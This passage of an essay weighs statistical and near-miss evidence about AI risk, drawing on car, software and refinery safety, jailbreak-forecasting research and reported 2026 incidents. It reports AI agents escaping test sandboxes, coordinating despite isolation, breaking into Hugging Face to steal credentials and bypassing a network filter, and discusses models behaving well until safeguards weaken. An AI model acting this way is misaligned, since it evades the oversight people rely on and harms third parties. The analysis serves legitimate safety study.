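Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have far more time to learn from mistakes than Yudkowsky expects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it and getting people to use them. They expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. If AI spreads that slowly, hospitals and banks will have time to find a system's faults before they depend on it, and developers will have time to fix them.

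They also distrust policies that depend on predicting a particular disaster. They put more weight on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks and recover from them. For example, they would rely more on email filters and other protections for recipients, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster.

Resilience makes a disaster less damaging even if nobody can predict it. In the two-period example, suppose that free precautions cut the possible loss from 150 to 100. Deploying now would then be worth 10, while waiting would be worth 9 even if it gave the company a perfect test. This is a strong argument for vaccines, backups and secure software. It is weaker when the possible harm is extinction or permanent loss of control, because the precautions would have to work the first time.

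Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already using AI for high-stakes work without waiting for their institutions to adapt. Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article for Asterisk magazine with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They agreed that the world would not stay normal if companies built and deployed AI with broadly human-level abilities within a decade. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

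Kraus thinks the years before superintelligence could bring visible disruptions, such as job losses, deepfake scams and bioterrorism, which could alarm the public enough to make governments act. That would give people more chances to learn, if the disruptions came first and were survivable.

Slow adoption gives people no extra time when an AI system causes harm before its developer releases it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, so it made no difference how slowly hospitals or banks were adopting AI.

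## What a record without disasters can prove

Nobody died in the break-in at Hugging Face, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. This record is some evidence that AI is safe, but its strength depends on how many uses the record covers and whether future uses will be like them.

### The rule of three

Suppose people use a system n times and a certain harm never happens. If each use has the same chance p of causing that harm, independent of the other uses, the chance of avoiding it is 1 − p for one use and (1 − p)^n for all n.

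A high harm rate would make a long clean record very unlikely. If each use independently causes harm with probability p, the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

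After a million uses without harm, the harm rate could therefore be as high as 3 per million. At that rate, a hospital that uses the system 100 times a day would see about one harm every nine years, while a chatbot with a billion uses a day would cause 3,000 harms a day.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. If people notice only one case in ten, the true rate could still be as high as 30 harms per million after a million uses with no known harm.

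### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

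The company could instead accept that there will be deaths and try to estimate the rate. To get within 20% of the true figure, it would need to record about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for a 95% interval. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take longer, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

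Injuries are much easier to study because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles without a reported injury could be enough.

Later driving records support this. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), driverless taxis run by the US company Waymo had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers in a comparison over just 7.1 million miles. Waymo has since passed 270 million miles and reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even with a count as small as 3, luck is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

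*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

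Companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers don't, so the IIHS researchers counted only the 22% of reported crashes that a reasonable person would probably have told the police about. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish their mileage.

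The evidence on deaths is still thin. At the average human rate, about three deaths would occur in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, which is only just far enough for a record without deaths to mean much. *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then struck and killed the rider. If that counts as one death, the distance needed for a meaningful record rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national death rate is also a rough benchmark, since Waymo's cars drive only on roads mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes.

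None of these researchers had to know how the cars' neural networks decide when to brake. O'Neil's approach works very well here, because crashes are common, visible and similar from one year to the next. But most of the evidence came from cars that were already carrying passengers.

### Software that must almost never fail

Some software has to be much more reliable than a driver. Critical systems on passenger aircraft are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even if a system just meets this standard, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software was this reliable.

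If software has run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This holds if failures come at a constant average rate, tests resemble real use, and the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. An engineer who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years.

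Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached a similar result at NASA without using an observer's prior beliefs. They assumed that the software has the same chance of failing on every input. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait ten billion hours on average to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years. An exception is a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly. If it gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait would be 16 days.

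Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired system.

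Engineers therefore need other evidence, such as a well-tested theory or the record of a very similar product. Littlewood and Strigini found that these sources added too little for complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognizes that such reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate safeguards. Backup software helps less than one might hope, because different teams' programs for the same job tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

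### Why a clean record is weaker evidence for AI

AI developers can build up a record of use much faster than aircraft engineers can. A chatbot with a billion uses a day could reach ten billion uses without harm in ten days, which would put the 95% upper bound on its harm rate at 3 in 10 billion. The bound holds only if the uses are independent and future uses are like past ones.

Developers replace their models within months and update them in between. A single update in April 2025 made ChatGPT sycophantic. An old model's record is evidence about a new model only if the two behave alike, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

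People also change what they use a model for. Suppose that a million uses caused no harm, but only 100 of them were requests for help with laboratory steps that could produce a pathogen. The upper bound on the rate of harm is 3 per million for all uses, but 3 per 100 for those requests. If the next model is good enough at biology to attract 100,000 such requests, the old record is consistent with up to 3,000 of them causing harm. Waymo had a milder version of this problem when it expanded to freeways. In May 2026 it paused freeway service to fix how its cars operated around construction sites.

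Attackers search for inputs that work, trying one wording after another, then reuse what they find and tell others. A prompt that ordinary users would type once in a billion conversations adds almost nothing to the average harm rate, but it may work nearly every time for an attacker who has found it.

Copies of a model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies use copies of the same model, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about one fails every day and people soon learn the rate. If they all share a fault that a single event can trigger, all 1,000 fail at once, on average after nearly three years without a failure. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases. A month without failures would rule out independent failures at this rate, but it would be only weak evidence against a shared fault, because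 97% of months would have no failures even if the fault existed.

Littlewood and Strigini report that the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990. That day, a fault in their shared software caused failures to spread from one switch to the next, and millions of long-distance calls failed over about nine hours.

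Trials may not be independent even when developers try to make them so. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated but had been exchanging messages, so they did not count as 1,200 independent trials.

### When one event outweighs the rest

Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the total. Deaths in wars and pandemics are heavy-tailed, but deaths in car crashes are not, because one crash seldom kills more than a few people.

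Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 deaths a year in small accidents and also have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million. The disaster adds 10,000 deaths a year on average, so the true average is 11,000. But there is a 97% chance that 30 years pass without the disaster. Statisticians who averaged the deaths over those years would report 1,000 a year. Their estimate would look precise but be too low by a factor of 11. If the disaster did happen in that period, they would report more than 300,000 a year, which is far too high.

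Recording more small events doesn't reveal how deadly the largest ones can be. Suppose that events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, so that for every 1,000 events that kill one person there are 100 that kill ten, 10 that kill a hundred and 1 that kills a thousand. Each size accounts for 1,000 deaths. A record of a few hundred events will probably include none that killed a thousand people, and nobody can tell from the smaller events whether the pattern stops at a thousand deaths or continues to a million.

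Even Waymo's record is weak evidence about the chance that a hacker or a faulty update disables every car at once, because its hundreds of millions of miles come from separate trips. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes.

### Forecasting rare outputs from smaller tests

Testers can learn more from a test with no failures if they know how close each use came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used this idea to predict what a model would do on many more queries than anyone had tested.

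A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call a query's chance of producing the unwanted output its elicitation probability. They forecast the largest ones as follows:

1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a poison gas.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p. Testers can run the query many times, but it is much cheaper to have the model calculate the probability of one particular harmful output.
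3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in 100,000 would reach, and convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate floods higher than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three distributions, and the line corresponds to the Gumbel distribution.

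As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries works 1 time in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 works 1 time in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will work 1 time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 will work 1 time in 10. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

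Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Anthropic models. They generated 100,000 queries per substance to check their forecasts. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000, although nearly all the probabilities were small.

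The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it gives developers false reassurance. A simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries, instead of the ten worst, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to work. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the instructions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

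Jones and colleagues tested increases of up to a thousandfold, since they needed the full set of queries to check their forecasts. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extend the line over a millionfold increase. The researchers think the method could work at such scales, but the forecast would still depend on ten points. Their test queries also came from the same source as the queries they were forecasting, and unlike real attackers, the simulated ones did not adapt when the model refused. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in it.

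*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) continues this work. It estimates the risk of each query efficiently, then uses extreme-value theory to forecast how risky the worst untried queries will be. For example, if one query in 100,000 exceeds some danger level, there is a 95% chance that 300,000 new queries include at least one that does. This is the rule of three in reverse. The calculation again assumes that the new queries come from the same distribution as the old ones.

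Both papers forecast what a model will write, not whether harm will follow. Someone who gets the instructions for a poison gas still needs the materials and the skill to use them, and developers can't tell from the model how likely that person is to have both. Within these limits, elicitation probabilities are a useful leading indicator, because they can rise before anybody sees the first bad output. To measure them, developers need access to the model and have to know which output they fear, but they don't have to understand why the model produces it.

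### Confident predictions of catastrophe

Sceptics can use the same arithmetic against people who say an AI catastrophe is likely. The rule of three gives only an upper bound on the rate of harm, and a rate of zero would always produce a record without disasters.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots have been in wide use for nearly four years without a catastrophe. If we count this as four yearly trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the annual chance of catastrophe is 53%. If the annual chance is 10%, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is 66%. If the annual chance is 0.1%, it is 99.6%. Someone who initially found these two estimates of the annual chance equally plausible should now favour the lower one by only about 60 to 40.

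After four years without a catastrophe, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 20% chance of one in the fifth. It gives the same 20% for any product that has been on sale for four years without a catastrophe, including a new kind of toaster. The figure depends heavily on the assumption that the observer starts with no idea of the rate, but people already have some idea of it for toasters.

This is a strong reply to anyone who presents a high probability of catastrophe as a statistical finding. It is less effective against Yudkowsky, who argues from how developers train AI systems and why a stronger system might behave differently. He may be wrong, but the absence of disasters from weaker systems cannot show that he is.

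The sceptics' reply also doesn't settle what developers should be allowed to do in the meantime. As in the small employer's audit, four years without a disaster are too little data to overturn a presumption of either safety or danger. Regulators therefore have to choose between the two presumptions on other grounds, such as whether a mistake could be undone.

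## Near misses and small harms as early warnings

When disasters are too rare to count, people can count smaller events and hope they predict the large ones. Safety engineers have tried this for almost a century. It has worked when the small events had the same causes as the large ones, and failed badly otherwise.

### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, studied more than 75,000 accident reports for his book *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He concluded that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. In 1966 Frank Bird produced a different triangle from 1.7 million reports: 1 serious injury, 10 minor ones, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses. Both men thought a company that prevented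 small accidents would also have fewer large ones.

Later figures varied widely. *The cost to Britain of workplace accidents* (Health and Safety Executive, 1999) gave 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for each death. *Safety and Health in Confined Spaces* (McManus, 1998) reported only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death among people working in confined spaces, such as tanks. Nobody can recheck Heinrich's numbers, because his files are lost.

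The ratio of minor accidents to deaths can also change from year to year, so a manager may not be able to rely on the past ratio at her own site. Anderson and Denkl (2010), in *The Heinrich Accident Triangle*, found that minor accidents in the oil and gas industry had fallen a lot, but deaths had stopped falling. They blamed supervisors who concentrated on common accidents and neglected rarer, more serious ones.

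Suppose a refinery has 95 injuries a year from falls and 5 from gas leaks, and each leak has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an explosion. The managers buy better boots and put up handrails, so injuries from falls drop to 45. But the pipes corrode, and injuries from leaks double to 10. Total injuries have fallen from 100 to 55, while the yearly chance of an explosion has risen from about 5% to about 10%.

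The managers would have seen the danger if they had counted leaks separately. A leak is a precursor, meaning an event that could have been the start of a disaster, and a fall isn't. For any one type of disaster:

rate of disasters = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes a disaster

Both numbers on the right can change. If the refinery stops repairing its gas detectors, each leak becomes more dangerous even if there are no more leaks than before.

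### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid then overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which probably caught fire when a pickup truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured more than 170 other people. The contractors who died had been working in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the equipment.

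The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that in July 2004 the refinery had reported its "best ever" injury rate to a senior BP executive. By then its equipment had been getting worse for about two years. Incidents in which liquid or gas escaped rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Senior executives considered intervening further but held back because injury rates had improved.

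Some people at the refinery recognized the danger, and a site plan dated 15 March 2005 warned that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

BP calculated its injury rate properly, as the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, though it counted a death the same as an injury. Most AI incident databases can't provide as good a numerator and denominator. But most workplace injuries come from falls or mishandled tools, which have little to do with how full a tower is. The federal workplace safety agency had made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

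The panel that BP appointed afterwards, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, reached the same view. It found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions (quoted by CBS News). A U.S. Department of Energy (2007) summary described the result as a "false sense of confidence". The panel also warned that time without an accident can make people complacent (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

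There had been smaller events worth counting before the 2005 disaster. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and BP investigated at most two of them as safety incidents. In over three-quarters of the tower's startups in the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range the instrument could measure. None of the eight releases had ended in a similar disaster. That may have reassured people, but it shouldn't have, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three, eight releases without a disaster are consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 31% per release.

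Anyone could have counted the injuries or the overfilled towers, but only someone who understood how a refinery explodes could have known which of the two mattered. This is a limit on O'Neil's advice. An auditor of mortgage decisions already knows which harm to look for, and it is the same harm she wants to prevent. But if she counts small harms in order to prevent a different, larger one, she needs a theory that connects them.

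According to Insurance Journal (2012), the Chemical Safety Board found that BP and its drilling contractor had again focused on injury rates before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, and one investigator described an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that refineries and chemical plants now develop and track safety indicators and focus more on preventing fires and explosions.

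### How nuclear regulators use broken parts

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the problem in time, with the reactor at only 9% of full power. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had not been warned about the near miss at Davis-Besse, and they made the same mistake. The reactor had been near full power, nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

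That year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* to find such events systematically. The program estimates how close each one came to damaging a reactor core. After a disruption such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage, given the safeguards that were working. If a safeguard was broken but not needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC treats such a fault as a precursor if it raised the chance by at least one in a million.

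One precursor from 2024 was an oil leak from an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State, caused by a failed gasket. The NRC lists it with a duration of 195 days. Emergency generators run the cooling pumps if the grid fails. The following calculation uses invented figures and a simplified plant with two generators:

1. The grid fails for a dangerously long time once in 50 years.
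2. When the grid fails, each generator has a 1 in 50 chance of not working.
3. If both generators are out, there is a 1 in 50 chance that the staff cannot cool the core in some other way.

With both generators working, core damage requires four failures, and its chance is (1/50)⁴, or about 0.16 in a million per year. If the leak disables one generator, core damage requires only three more failures, and its chance is (1/50)³, or 8 in a million per year. The difference is 7.84 in a million per year. The leak lasted 195 days, so it raised the chance of core damage by 7.84 × 195/365, or about 4 in a million. That is four times the NRC's threshold, although in the example the grid never failed and nobody was hurt.

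The NRC can therefore assign a number to an event that caused no harm. It does this using a model of each plant that sets out the ways the core could melt, along with the failure rates of the parts. Engineers get many of those rates by counting failures, since generators and pumps fail fairly often across a large fleet. The NRC says it also uses the program's findings to update the plant models. The program is still running, and the NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

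Such a model is only as accurate as its list of accidents. In the example, multiplying the chances assumes that the failures are independent. If a single flood could cut off the grid and drown both generators, the true chance of core damage would depend mainly on how often such floods happen. Real plants have shared weaknesses too. In the NRC's list for 2024, one failed part counted as a precursor at both reactors of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania.

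### Whether AI has such a model

The nearest counterpart for AI uses warning levels instead of probabilities. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They propose seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorized efforts to obtain resources. Their six warning levels run from 0, when nobody has seen any indicator, to 5, when corrective measures no longer work. They think people would probably lose control gradually, which would give time for warnings.

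The Hugging Face attack, five months later, shows how hard these levels are to apply. An official could assign it to level 1, which covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, because the agents were taking a test. But the official could also choose level 4, which includes strategic concealment and measurable harm, because the agents broke into another company and stole credentials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make this a security priority, but an official who chose level 4 still wouldn't know whether the chance was 5% or 0.05%.

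An analyst could start building a better model by listing the safeguards in the Hugging Face case. The test environment failed to contain the agents, and the separation between agents failed to stop them working together, but Hugging Face's own monitoring worked. The analyst would then need the probability that agents with a more destructive aim would have defeated the remaining safeguards, which nobody has a sound way to estimate.

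More data would help, but developers replace their models so often that failure rates go out of date. Unlike a diesel generator during a grid outage, a capable agent might also behave well while safeguards are strong and badly once it recognizes that they are weak. Multiplying average failure rates would then badly understate the danger.

Analysts also need people to report near misses. At Texas City, according to the site's own plan, people were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) cites a similar fear to argue that near misses should generally be reported through voluntary channels instead of mandatory ones. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but fear does discourage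 reporting.

### Present harms as the warning

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. They wanted regulators to deal with harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview that year that his worries were different from Gebru's, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

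Gebru and her co-authors argued mainly about priorities. Other researchers have argued that present harms also show where larger ones would come from. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that today's systems could contribute indirectly to an existential catastrophe, even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

The best evidence for the ethics side comes from small harms whose causes could plainly produce larger ones. The hospital program in Obermeyer and colleagues' study gave Black patients too little help because its makers had trained it to predict costs, although they cared about illness. ChatGPT became sycophantic partly because OpenAI had rewarded it for winning approval, although the company wanted good answers. In both cases, developers trained a system on a measurable stand-in for what they wanted. Christiano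 thinks society could lose control of its future in this way. Anyone who studied the hospital program in 2019 had good reason to expect something like the ChatGPT episode of 2025.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

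Her main example is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, and AI-driven surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers can get into millions of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system intended any of this or could have caused it alone.

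Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread worldwide, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and she calls for better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find. But she doesn't say which signals would show that a society was close to catastrophe, and her account needs those signals if present harms are to serve as warnings.

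A simple model shows why a count of small harms wouldn't be enough. Suppose that each failure, such as a blackout or a bank run, causes r further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to 1 + r + r² + ... failures in total, which adds up to 1/(1 − r) as long as r is less than 1:

| Further failures caused by each failure (r) | Average total from one initial failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
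| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit in the model |

The number of initial failures could stay the same for years while r gradually rose from 0.5 to 0.99. Someone who counted only AI-generated scams or hacked refrigerators would see nothing unusual. To detect the change, she would have to measure r, either by tracing which failures caused which others or by checking whether hospitals, banks and power companies were taking longer to recover from ordinary shocks. Both methods rely on observing outcomes and don't require looking inside a neural network. But they do require a theory of how the parts of a society depend on each other, the kind of knowledge that BP lacked and the NRC has.

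### Dangers without small harms to count

People who focus on AI safety reply that some catastrophes have no smaller version with the same cause. Finding that a bank's model turns down creditworthy women does not show whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, and ending discrimination in lending would not change the risk of an engineered pandemic.

Other dangers appear only above a certain level of capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes 20 steps in a row and that an AI system has to get every one of them right:

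| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

The system improves steadily at the individual steps, but attacks soon go from almost never succeeding to succeeding most of the time. A count of completed attacks would show little until late in this process. Measuring the individual steps would give much earlier warning, which is one reason to test systems before release instead of waiting for incidents.

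The hardest case is a system that behaves well until it can gain enough by misbehaving, like Yudkowsky's dishonest borrower, who waits for something worth stealing. Before that point, the system causes no small harms to count.

This is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that evidence for policy should include modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. It notes that powerful AI could cause irreversible harm and that experts disagree about how likely this is.

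The ethics side can reasonably reply that present harms can reveal weaknesses in regulation, even when they have different causes from catastrophic harms and tell us nothing about the next model. Lenders and AI developers may present different dangers, but the same kinds of institutions have to deal with both. New York City couldn't get most employers to publish a simple audit of their hiring software, or even find out which employers were using it. A government that can't enforce that rule is unlikely to do better with a company whose model might help to start a pandemic.

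### The agent incidents of 2026

In the 2026 break-ins, AI agents got out of their test environments and used other people's computers without permission. Any attempt by an AI system to seize power would probably need both steps, so the break-ins were evidence about that danger. In the Texas City comparison, they were more like an overfilled tower than a worker's fall. They were much weaker evidence about other dangers, such as pandemics or the slow decline of public trust.

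The companies involved responded by pausing some of their training and testing. For two weeks, OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

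On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

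Eight days after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI then paused most work in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The company made this costly decision without waiting for the model to hurt customers.

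AI companies otherwise continued much as before. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk, on 3 September, within a week of restarting its largest training run. Anthropic released a new flagship model on 22 September, and Google announced one eight days later. Every pause was voluntary, so the company that made it could reverse it. In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

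Governments did less than the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The United States and China also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, which could help a great deal in an emergency but doesn't prevent one.

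### What people had expected from warning shots

AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for an AI failure that is serious enough to alarm people but leaves them able to respond. They have disagreed for years about whether warning shots would happen and whether anyone would act on them.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He described an experiment in which smoke poured into a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. He predicted that no event would make reacting to human-level AI socially acceptable in this way. Events in the autumn of 2026 count partly against his prediction, since the heads of rival companies said publicly that the industry should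 slow down. But Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith considered a much larger warning shot, in which AI systems sought power in ways that did more than a trillion dollars of damage. He guessed that, if this happened, there was a 40% chance of it growing until it permanently disempowered nearly everyone, so he thought it somewhat more likely that people would stop the systems first. The incidents of 2026 did far less damage than that, so they don't test his estimate.

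Kraus expected visible disruptions to frighten the public into making governments act. The disruptions have come, but governments have so far adopted few binding rules, though a few months is a short time to pass a law. Congress has passed major safety laws after past disasters, but usually ones that had killed many people.

Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that people might not respond seriously until they had a clear warning shot, and that they might never get a medium-sized one if they were good at stopping small failures. OpenAI and Anthropic are now repairing the weaknesses that their agents exploited. If the repairs work, the companies will have fewer break-ins to report in 2027. But reports would also fall if agents got better at avoiding detection, so the companies will need to show which has happened.

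## Tests before release as early warnings

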